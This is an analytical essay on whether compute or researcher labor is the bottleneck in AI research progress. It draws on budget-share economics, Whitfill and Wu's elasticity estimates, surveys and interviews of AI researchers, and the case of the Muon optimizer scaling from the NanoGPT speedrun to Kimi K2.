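Suppose a laboratory pays w for a year of a researcher's time and r for a unit of chip time, and its progress follows the Cobb-Douglas function Y = L^a × K^(1−a). One more dollar spent on researchers raises progress by aY/(wL). One more dollar spent on chips raises it by (1−a)Y/(rK). A laboratory that spends well keeps these two amounts equal, which means that

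**wL / rK = a / (1 − a)**

The left side is spending on labor divided by spending on research compute. For OpenAI in 2024, it was $700 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.7, which gives a = 0.41. Doubling the number of researchers would then have multiplied progress by 1.33, and doubling research compute by 1.50. Compute would have been the bottleneck by a small margin.

That answer depends heavily on which costs one counts. AI researchers receive much of their pay in stock, which the salary figure leaves out. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40% of total pay, which would raise OpenAI's labor costs from $700 million to $1.75 billion. Some of the $3 billion for training compute probably paid for experiments, which would raise the figure for experimental compute. The table shows the value of *a* under different choices.

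| Compute counted as research | Labor at $0.7 billion (salaries) | Labor at $1.75 billion (all pay) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute only, $1 billion | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Research plus half of training, $2.5 billion | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Research plus all training, $4 billion | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula falls within this range, but so do values that make compute several times as important as labor. Since the salary figure probably includes pay for people who do no research, the true values may be somewhat lower than those in the table. Compute matters more than labor on most of these choices, and labor matters more only if almost none of the training budget paid for experiments.

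### When spending shares mislead

The argument assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at a fixed price, but chips have often been rationed. Suppose the true exponents are 0.5 each and a laboratory has $2 billion to spend. It would like to spend $1 billion on chips but can get only $500 million worth, so it spends the other $1.5 billion on staff. An outsider looking at the budget would conclude that the labor exponent a is 0.75 and that labor is the bottleneck, even though the laboratory is short of chips.

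There are signs that compute is in short supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of chip time rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for a tight supply. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent chips from xAI, a competitor, possibly well above the normal price. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links its current capacity to purchases it made 12 to 18 months earlier, so each year's budget partly reflects old forecasts.

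Anthropic's accounts suggest that a chip can be worth much more than its price. The company has told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers, yet it kept at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use. If one more chip for customers would have earned roughly the average, Anthropic's managers must value a research chip at several times its price. Compute's exponent would then be larger than its spending share. But the customers Anthropic turned away may have been worth much less than the average, so the gap could be small.

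Labor spending has similar problems, but they bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A fast-growing company has to train new people and find managers for them, and salaries don't include these costs. If a laboratory stops hiring because it can't absorb more people, labor's share of its spending understates what another productive researcher would add.

One reader of an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper used this kind of mismatch to question the whole approach. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, which makes labor's exponent about 2.5 times as large as compute's. But he thought Anthropic spent only about 28 cents on researchers for each dollar of research compute, so the ratio from his guess was about nine times the ratio of spending. With OpenAI's 70 cents, it would still be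 about 3.5 times as large.

Either the guess was wrong or the laboratory was not dividing its money as the theory assumes. The authors replied that the theory may need changing, because fast hiring is costly and large buyers of chips get discounts. Both effects have probably changed over the years.

### The pay packages of 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading laboratories by hiring their staff. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages. Press reports put the largest offers at more than $100 million over several years. Such offers seem to show that AI companies lack talent above all.

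Meta's offers are good evidence that the best researchers are hard to replace. Meta would not have made them if it could have got the same work from a larger number of ordinary hires. This fits Tadepalli's objection to economic models in which enough weak researchers always equal a strong one.

Such large pay packages are much weaker evidence that labor limits progress more than compute does, because a researcher's value rises with the number of chips that depend on her judgment. A package worth $100 million over four years costs $25 million a year. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research compute could instead use that $25 million to buy 2.5% more. With the exponents from OpenAI's salary figures, the extra compute would speed up progress by about 1.5%, so hiring the researcher is the better use of the money if she speeds it up by more than that.

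At a laboratory with ten times the budget for research compute, $25 million buys only 0.25% more chips, and the hire is worth the money if she adds at least 0.15%. The most a company should be willing to pay for the same person therefore rises tenfold, even though talent is no scarcer. Rapid growth in compute could produce record pay packages by itself. Zuckerberg also promised that the new group would have "industry-leading levels of compute", which suggests the people he was recruiting didn't want to work without it.

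Some of the money spent on researchers also buys things other than research. Hiring from a competitor brings in knowledge of its methods and slows its work. Raising pay to keep existing staff increases spending on labor without adding any labor. Both inflate labor's share of the budget.

Competition for staff can also make the share too low. If hiring one more researcher at a higher salary forces a laboratory to raise everyone else's pay, the hire's total cost is well above her salary. The laboratory then stops hiring even though another researcher would still add more per dollar of salary than another chip would per dollar of rent.

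The packages also went to a small number of people. Fifty such packages at $25 million a year would cost $1.25 billion, less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025. The packages show that a few people have rare judgment or valuable knowledge, but a laboratory could still gain little from a thousand more researchers of ordinary ability.

### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

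A single year's budget can at best give the exponent a. It contains no information about σ, the elasticity of substitution, which determines what happens when one input grows much more than the other. Estimating σ requires data on how laboratories changed their mix of inputs as prices changed.

Chips have become much cheaper per calculation over the past decade, while researchers have not. If laboratories responded by buying so much more compute that its share of the budget rose, the two inputs are substitutes, with σ above 1. If the share fell despite the lower price, they are complements. A constant share would point to Cobb-Douglas.

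Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure this for AI laboratories. They assume that each laboratory gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. With the CES function, the cheapest mix of research compute K and researchers L then satisfies

**ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant**

If wages double relative to chip prices and compute per researcher goes up fourfold, σ is 2. They estimate the slope by regression and give each company its own constant, so a company that has always used a lot of compute per person doesn't distort the result. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025.

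The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods listed add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Chip prices are rental rates per unit of computation, based on guesses about which chips each company was using.

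They had reliable wage totals only from DeepMind's financial statements up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For training compute, they added up Epoch AI's estimates for each company's models in a given year. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on The Information's figures for OpenAI in 2024.

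### Two versions with opposite results

In the baseline version, K is research compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Including Whitfill and Wu's own uncertainty about the data raises the standard error to 0.66. At the estimated value, compute and labor would be strong substitutes, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up by adding labor.

The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory could run. The price of one such experiment depends on the price of chips and on K_tra, the compute of a frontier training run. Putting this into the same cost calculation adds one term to the equation:

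**ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(K_tra) + constant**

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty about the data is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The same events can support both conclusions. Suppose that over some years wages stay the same, chip prices fall to a tenth of their starting level, the number of researchers grows tenfold, and both training compute and research compute grow a thousandfold. Compute per researcher has then risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.

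If we count near-frontier experiments instead, the laboratory can still run as many as before, because research compute and the size of training runs grew by the same factor. Each experiment costs 100 times as much, since it takes 1,000 times the computation at a tenth of the price. Experiments per researcher have fallen tenfold while their relative price has risen 100-fold, so σ is 0.5.

The assumption that useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models therefore reverses the result. If they must, research compute has become more expensive, and laboratories kept paying for it as though they had no alternative. If small experiments remain informative, compute has become cheap, and laboratories bought a lot of it.

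### How much the estimates can bear

The estimate near zero is less informative than it looks because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. A company that keeps running the same number of experiments while their price rises sharply looks as if it can't do without them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

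The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, because K is a third of it. The training compute term on the right therefore accounts for all the changes in K, and σ is estimated only from how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. The second version fits 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from using the same numbers on both sides.

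The baseline estimate is probably too high, for a different reason. Training runs grew for many reasons besides cheaper chips, including investors' money and evidence that bigger models work better. The baseline cannot account for these, so it attributes the growth in compute per employee to falling chip prices to the extent that their timing matches. It therefore exaggerates how readily laboratories replace people with chips.

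Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations. The errors in the table are standard errors that do not include their uncertainty about the data.

| Variation | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 (error 0.34) | −0.10 (error 0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 (error 0.67) | −0.77 (error 0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (error 0.45) | −0.13 (error 0.13) |
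| DeepMind only | 2.30 (error 0.56) | −0.01 (error 0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (error 0.10) | −0.13 (error 0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (error 0.31) | 0.13 (error 0.38) |

The estimate in the last row is meant to rule out the possibility that something else, such as better research tools, raised both researchers' pay and the compute each of them could use. It uses only the part of the change in relative prices that can be predicted from local wages for skilled workers. Those wages affect what a laboratory has to pay but shouldn't otherwise affect how it does research.

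The paper describes the results as qualitatively the same in every variation. This is true of the second column but not the first. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements or roughly Cobb-Douglas. The estimate from 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out a value of 1. The data cover only four companies, and with so few, the usual formulas tend to give standard errors that are too small.

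In an early version of their work, they preferred the result near zero. They reasoned that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed a great deal. They also warned that this reasoning was far from conclusive. With research compute set at a fixed fraction of training compute, the estimate would have changed even if the baseline were correct, so the change doesn't show which result is right. In the paper, they leave the choice open and note that the baseline has better data.

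Another reader of the early version pointed out the thirtyfold gap between OpenAI's reported research spending and the amount that Epoch AI's database implies. The authors agreed that the gap should make people less confident in the results, but replied that such an error would not affect σ if it stayed about the same size, because the constant would absorb it. That is correct, but a gap that widened as relative wages rose would bias the estimate, and nobody has the yearly figures to check.

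Another objection was that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, as Forethought also argues, so the real price of research compute has fallen even faster than rental rates. The authors accepted this point for the baseline. Suppose that algorithms also became 100 times as efficient in the made-up history above. Effective compute per researcher would have risen 10,000-fold in response to a 1,000-fold change in relative prices, and σ would be 1.33 instead of 2. The correction moves the baseline closer to Cobb-Douglas but doesn't change the second version, where the effect of better algorithms cancels out.

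The paper also acknowledges that σ may have changed as the industry grew and could change again. If σ fell below 1 after AI systems had begun to add a lot of research labor, progress could speed up for a while and then slow for lack of compute.

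## What researchers say holds them back

Researchers know things that a laboratory's budget doesn't show, such as which ideas nobody had time to try and which experiments never got chips. In a 2022 survey, American AI researchers put talent ahead of compute, but in a small set of interviews in 2024, most of the laboratory staff named compute as the main limit. Differences in who answered and what they were asked explain much of this apparent conflict.

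### The Georgetown survey

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, ran the survey in mid-2022 and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives a peer-reviewed account. CSET listed about 27,000 people who had published in leading journals and conferences and about 3,900 people with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2% of the list. Two-thirds of the people who finished the survey worked at universities.

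Each respondent chose the project from the past five years that had contributed most to research in their field, and rated how important various inputs had been to its success. Of the respondents, 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. They rated each input separately, so they could rate all of them as important.

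The researchers also had to choose what they would spend money on first if the budget for their current project doubled. About 52% would hire people (either researchers or programmers and engineers), about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. But many of these researchers don't pay for their chips by the hour. Among the academics, 82% used machines on their own premises that were already paid for. A professor whose university supplies the chips would naturally spend new money on people.

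CSET also asked how often in the past two years respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and compute and people did not differ significantly as reasons for revising. A lack of compute seems to have made projects smaller more often than it stopped them.

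The order of the answers depended on how the question was worded. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Taken alone, these answers would make compute look like the scarcer input. Gelles and colleagues suggest that fewer respondents chose staff because researchers may not want help from people they haven't vetted.

The survey is weak evidence about frontier laboratories mainly because its respondents used so little compute. Its heaviest category of users starts at about 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of one AI chip's time) for a researcher's most compute-intensive project, equivalent to about six chips running for a year. Respondents who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often made it their first budget priority. If this trend continues to the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, researchers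 there should care about compute much more than the average respondent did.

Part of the trend comes from researchers choosing work that suits their resources. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute shortages affect only a small minority of AI researchers. But that minority works on large, general-purpose models, the main business of frontier laboratories.

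Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, but 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. People who design algorithms for a living have a reason to expect algorithms to matter, and according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might have affected these answers.

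### What laboratory staff told interviewers

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories. Owen (2024) reports in *Automation of AI R&D* that all eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were vital to a project, though these seemed to take little time. One participant kept a spreadsheet by hand to organize training jobs.

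By this account, labor takes up most of a researcher's day, but it may not be the bottleneck, because a project can still be waiting for an experiment while its researcher writes code for the next one. Owen warns that the hours an AI system saves could overstate or understate its effect on progress. Three participants mentioned compute as an obstacle to automation, because they thought laboratories might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models rather than for running AI agents.

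Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) addresses more directly what more labor would achieve. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labor. The copies would run on extra chips, and the compute for experiments and training would keep growing as it had in recent years. The interviewers then asked how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of normal progress.

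| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5x, 2–2.5x, 3x |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 or 4 | 10x, 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 | 3x, 5–10x |

Most of the five researchers said waiting for experiments to run would be the main constraint. One said compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of jobs to run. Another thought fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) uses little compute and is limited more by a lack of talent.

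In the CES formula from the first section, with equal weights on labor and compute, a 900-fold increase in labor speeds up progress 2-fold if the inputs are strong complements (ρ = −1), 10-fold if they are mild complements (ρ = −0.2), and 30-fold under Cobb-Douglas. The five researchers' answers all fall below 30-fold but cover most of this range, so they don't settle how well labor can replace compute.

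Even so, the answers probably understate what labor could do for algorithmic progress. The interviewers asked about AI capabilities in general, which also improve through larger training runs, and adding more researchers doesn't make the chips for those runs arrive sooner. A laboratory that made ten years of progress in two would have only two years of growth in compute to draw on.

The researchers disagreed even about how their own companies work. Researcher 5 thought that dividing people and chips better among teams would speed up a project by only 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it might speed it up 10 to 100 times. Forethought found all five through professional contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress. One researcher was glad that others saw compute as a bottleneck, since the idea of an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying".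 Wanting compute to be a bottleneck may make people more likely to believe that it is.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted a larger set of interviews in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. One scientist at a frontier company instead named human time, saying that it "currently is a very key constraint on progress" and would stop being one when models could judge their own work.

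The interviewers asked what might stand in the way of automating AI research, and an automated researcher would by definition remove most of the shortage of human labor. The count of 11 therefore doesn't show that interviewees considered compute a bigger constraint than labor. It also combines people who thought more spending would solve the compute problem with people who saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Only the first author sorted the answers into categories, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

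More recently, between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much more value they created with AI. In a later note, METR (2026) puts self-reported productivity gains at about twofold in its own work and about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, and urges a great deal of caution about both. These numbers measure an increase in labor. Judging how much labor matters would also require knowing how much faster the whole laboratory progressed as a result, and how much faster it would have progressed with more chips instead.

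### Karpathy and the human bottleneck

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that people were now holding research back. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he had spent months adjusting the training of a GPT-2 model by hand, and that an AI agent then took a single night to find improvements he had missed. He advised researchers that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", and thought that those at the major laboratories trusted their intuition too much.

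Karpathy limited the claim to work with an objective metric and expected AI to do worse on anything "softer". In his example, the agent could make a change, train a small model that needed little compute, check the result and try again without asking anyone. When an experiment is short and a program can score it, a person who has to approve each step is very likely to be the slowest part of the process. If each test took a thousand chips for a week, removing that person would save little time.

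Ted Moskovitz, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how models improve with scale, described that more expensive kind of work at a conference in 2026. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he says that "running a controlled experiment is hard" because so many things change at once, and that researchers need to know what they can and can't conclude from an experiment. His team weighs the costs and benefits of each experiment and tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits to a large training run, so good judgment saves compute. Moskovitz thought that Anthropic's Mythos model had better research taste than earlier models but was still "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps meaning the average at Anthropic.

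Neither man said that his employer or field would progress faster with twice the people than with twice the chips. The same laboratory can, on the same day, have both the loop Karpathy described, in which chips sat idle until a person acted, and the efforts to avoid wasting chips that Moskovitz described.

### Full chips and long queues

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches how a laboratory might divide its chips. Most go to a big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs. While one team writes code or studies its results, another uses the chips for its experiments. The sketch may give too much to the big run, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

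In a laboratory like this, the chips are always in use, so every team has to wait for them. Teams also don't pay for chips out of their salary budgets, so they have good reason to ask for more.

Suppose a laboratory has ten equal teams, each team's output follows Greenblatt's formula, and the laboratory's progress is the sum of their outputs. Doubling one team's chips raises its output by 37%. If the chips come equally from the other nine teams, each of those loses a ninth of its chips and about 5% of its output. Together the nine lose the equivalent of 46% of one team's output, so the laboratory slows down by about 1%. The team is right to ask for the chips, even though the managers are right to refuse and labor, with an exponent of 0.55, is the more important input.

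Another researcher can help even when a laboratory's chips are all in use, because a new idea is worth running if it beats the worst experiment that the team would otherwise run. An unsigned reader comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, claims that teams at top laboratories always queue enough experiments to use their whole compute budget, so a new researcher helps only if her ideas are better than average. The comment is a weak source, and its standard for new ideas is too high.

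One of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If so, a laboratory whose chips are all in use could still gain a lot from more people, because it could choose its experiments from a larger pool of ideas. But it would have to recognize the good ideas before testing them. Two of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that the hard part of research was recognizing good ideas, not coming up with them.

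### Who is answering

CSET found that academics were more likely than researchers at companies to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they weren't significantly more worried about the next decade. How worried researchers were depended more on how much compute they already used than on where they worked. Academics who used a lot of compute worried most, perhaps because they do the same kind of work as companies but don't have the same budgets.

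Laboratory staff know more about frontier research, but they aren't a neutral sample. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that strong believers in rapid AI progress tend to leave universities for the laboratories. Anyone who joined a company because it planned to train ever larger models probably already thought compute was important.

Executives also need to raise money for chips. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and therefore have to manage investors' expectations. This gives executives a reason to tell investors that compute limits progress, whether or not it is true. Meta's promise of plentiful compute to its recruits shows only that researchers want chips.

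### Questions that would help

Some surveys cover only one input. Gelles and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least 50%, but it had no comparable question about talent. The result can't show which input matters more, since the experts might have predicted an even larger speedup from unlimited talent.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers about doubling researchers, doubling compute, and doubling both. Their question avoids this problem because it increases each input by the same percentage. It also concerns new chips for the whole company, so nobody can count a transfer from another team as a gain.

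The answer for doubling both inputs is a useful check. It would be 2 if progress depended only on those inputs and nobody duplicated anyone else's work. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's paper made guesses about Anthropic that, with constant exponents, would give only 1.77. A manager who gave such an answer should be able to say what causes the shortfall, such as duplicated work or a lack of data.

The wording would have to specify whether the company gets a month or two years to adjust, whether the new staff are as good as the current staff, and how many of them are engineers, because managers could otherwise make different assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role for the same reason. Managers also need a unit of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without recent AI systems would equal one week with them.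 The same form would work here: how many weeks with today's staff would equal one week with twice as many?

Doubling the research staff is too small a change to reveal σ. Asking managers about a tenfold increase would reveal more, but few have seen their staff grow that much while their chips stayed the same, so most would be guessing, as Forethought's five researchers were.

Managers have more experience with small losses of chips or staff than with large ones. They could say which experiments they canceled, and how long results were delayed, the last time a product launch took chips away from research or several people left a team at once. CSET's question about rejected, revised and abandoned projects is a good model because it is about what people did rather than what they want.

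It would also help to ask managers how many more chips they would need to keep the same pace of progress after losing one researcher in ten. Under Greenblatt's formula, the answer is about 14%. If the exponents still add up to 1, an answer of 30% would imply a labor exponent of about 0.71, and an answer of 5% would imply one of about 0.32. Keeping the answers anonymous would reduce the temptation to impress investors. The best people to ask are probably those who divide the chips among teams, since they see both the experiments that run and the requests they turn down.

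## Whether small experiments predict large training runs

Whitfill and Wu got opposite estimates of σ depending on whether they counted all research compute or only experiments near the size of a frontier training run. Which count is right depends on how well small experiments predict large runs.

The best public evidence concerns optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights after each batch of training text. Researchers often propose new ones and test them on small models. One of these, Muon, started in a public contest and has since been used in training runs millions of times larger.

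### Muon and the NanoGPT speedrun

For most of the past decade, the standard optimizer was AdamW. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. AdamW adjusts each weight separately. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, divides the first by the square root of the second, and multiplies the result by the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

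Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, treated the weights of each layer as a matrix instead. Any update to such a matrix has the form

**M = UΣVᵀ**

where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of the update in each. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so the layer changes by about the same amount in every direction.

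Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. After an initial rescaling, each round replaces every strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then alternates between about 0.7 and 1.1. Five rounds are enough, because Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that ten gave a more accurate result but not a better model.

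Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, averaged over enough runs to rule out luck. They can change the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates), but not the training text.

The contest started from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model that took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to train. Contestants cut this to 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, according to the project description on Trendshift's *AI prompts*. Training time fell 15-fold and the number of tokens almost 14-fold, so nearly all of the speedup came from learning more from each token. Jordan and colleagues credit Muon with improving the record by a factor of 1.35. AI agents have since joined the contest,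 and METR's *Notes* include an analysis of their contributions.

Gains in this contest are hard to exaggerate, because anyone can tune the current record holder and a new method then has to beat the tuned version. But Muon's gain was for a model with 124 million parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP for a 3-minute run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five million times as much.

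### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank when Moonshot first tried larger models and more text. Liu and colleagues found that some weights kept growing until the chips' 16-bit number format could no longer represent them precisely. They added weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

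Another problem with the formula is that Muon's changes to individual weights shrink as the longer side of the matrix grows. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change is 1/√max(A, B), which is 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/128 when it is 16,384. A learning rate that suits a small model is therefore too low for a large one. Liu and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by √max(A, B). They needed few chips to find this because they worked it out with algebra and tested it in a partial run of another 800-million-parameter model.

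With both changes, they trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters using each optimizer. Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon and compared it with a matching model trained with AdamW after 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored 37.2 on one coding test, against 29.3 for the AdamW model. The two were nearly equal on a broad knowledge test, and the AdamW model scored higher on a reasoning test.

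Moonshot met the next obstacle when it tried to scale Muon to hundreds of billions of parameters, as Jianlin Su of Moonshot recounts in *QK Clip*. In each attention layer, the model scores every pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other. The scores determine how much each token draws on the others. The technical report *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters whose highest scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high often cause sudden jumps in the loss and can ruin a run.

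The fix, called QK-Clip, sets a limit of 100 on attention scores. If the highest score in some part of the attention layer is 400, QK-Clip halves both the query weights and the key weights there after the update, which cuts the score to a quarter. Kimi K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in the loss. The highest scores stayed at the limit early on and settled below it after about 30% of the training steps.

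The speedrun was very unlikely to reveal this problem, both because its models are small and because its contestants already normalize queries and keys, which keeps the attention scores bounded. Moonshot couldn't normalize them because of the memory-saving form of attention it had chosen for Kimi K2. The failure came from a combination of optimizer, size and attention design that no earlier test had included. Still, Moonshot found it in a model with about a twentieth of Kimi K2's parameters.

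Moonshot also needed Muon to run efficiently on thousands of chips. One theoretical estimate was that Muon would add 0.5% more computation for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a related optimizer, objects that this estimate assumed the chips never duplicate each other's work, when the software of the time couldn't prevent such duplication. Engineers have since kept the slowdown small. In NVIDIA's measurements on Kimi K2, each chip did 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself with Muon, about 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW. DeepSeek also adopted Muon for its V4 model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

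### A gain that shrinks with size

Researchers had good reason to doubt claims about new training methods. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Most gave no meaningful improvement, and those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that codebase. The paper covers transfer across software and tasks, not model sizes, but it shows how often a published gain depends on the original experimental conditions.

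*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers compared a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That alone could account for most of the twofold gains that other papers claimed.

To avoid this, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care, at four model sizes from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount (about 20 tokens per parameter). For the smaller runs, they changed one hyperparameter (a value researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate) at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until no change did.

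This was too expensive to do everywhere, so they identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale and tuned only those in the next settings. For the largest model, they predicted the best values by fitting the formula

**h = αN^(−A) D^(−B) + β**

to the earlier results, where h is the hyperparameter, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. When they checked this for AdamW by tuning the 1.2-billion-parameter model directly, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

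The speed-up is the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the rival optimizer needed. No rival had a speed-up above 1.4, and the best ones, including Muon, all treat weights as matrices. Their speed-up fell from about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 at the next two sizes and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At 1.2 billion, Muon no longer did better than AdamW on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

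The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but other matrix-based optimizers overtook it at eight times or more. Two optimizers' loss curves can also cross near the end of a run, when the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing unfinished runs, which Liu and colleagues did with Moonlight. A laboratory that stops its tests early to save compute may choose the worse optimizer.

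### Larger models and larger batches

The predicted crossover at 7 billion parameters has not held up in later, larger tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, compared the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. The largest runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 35 times as much as Wen and colleagues' largest. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with twice the batch size. Muon's average score was higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on math (80.8 against 84.0).

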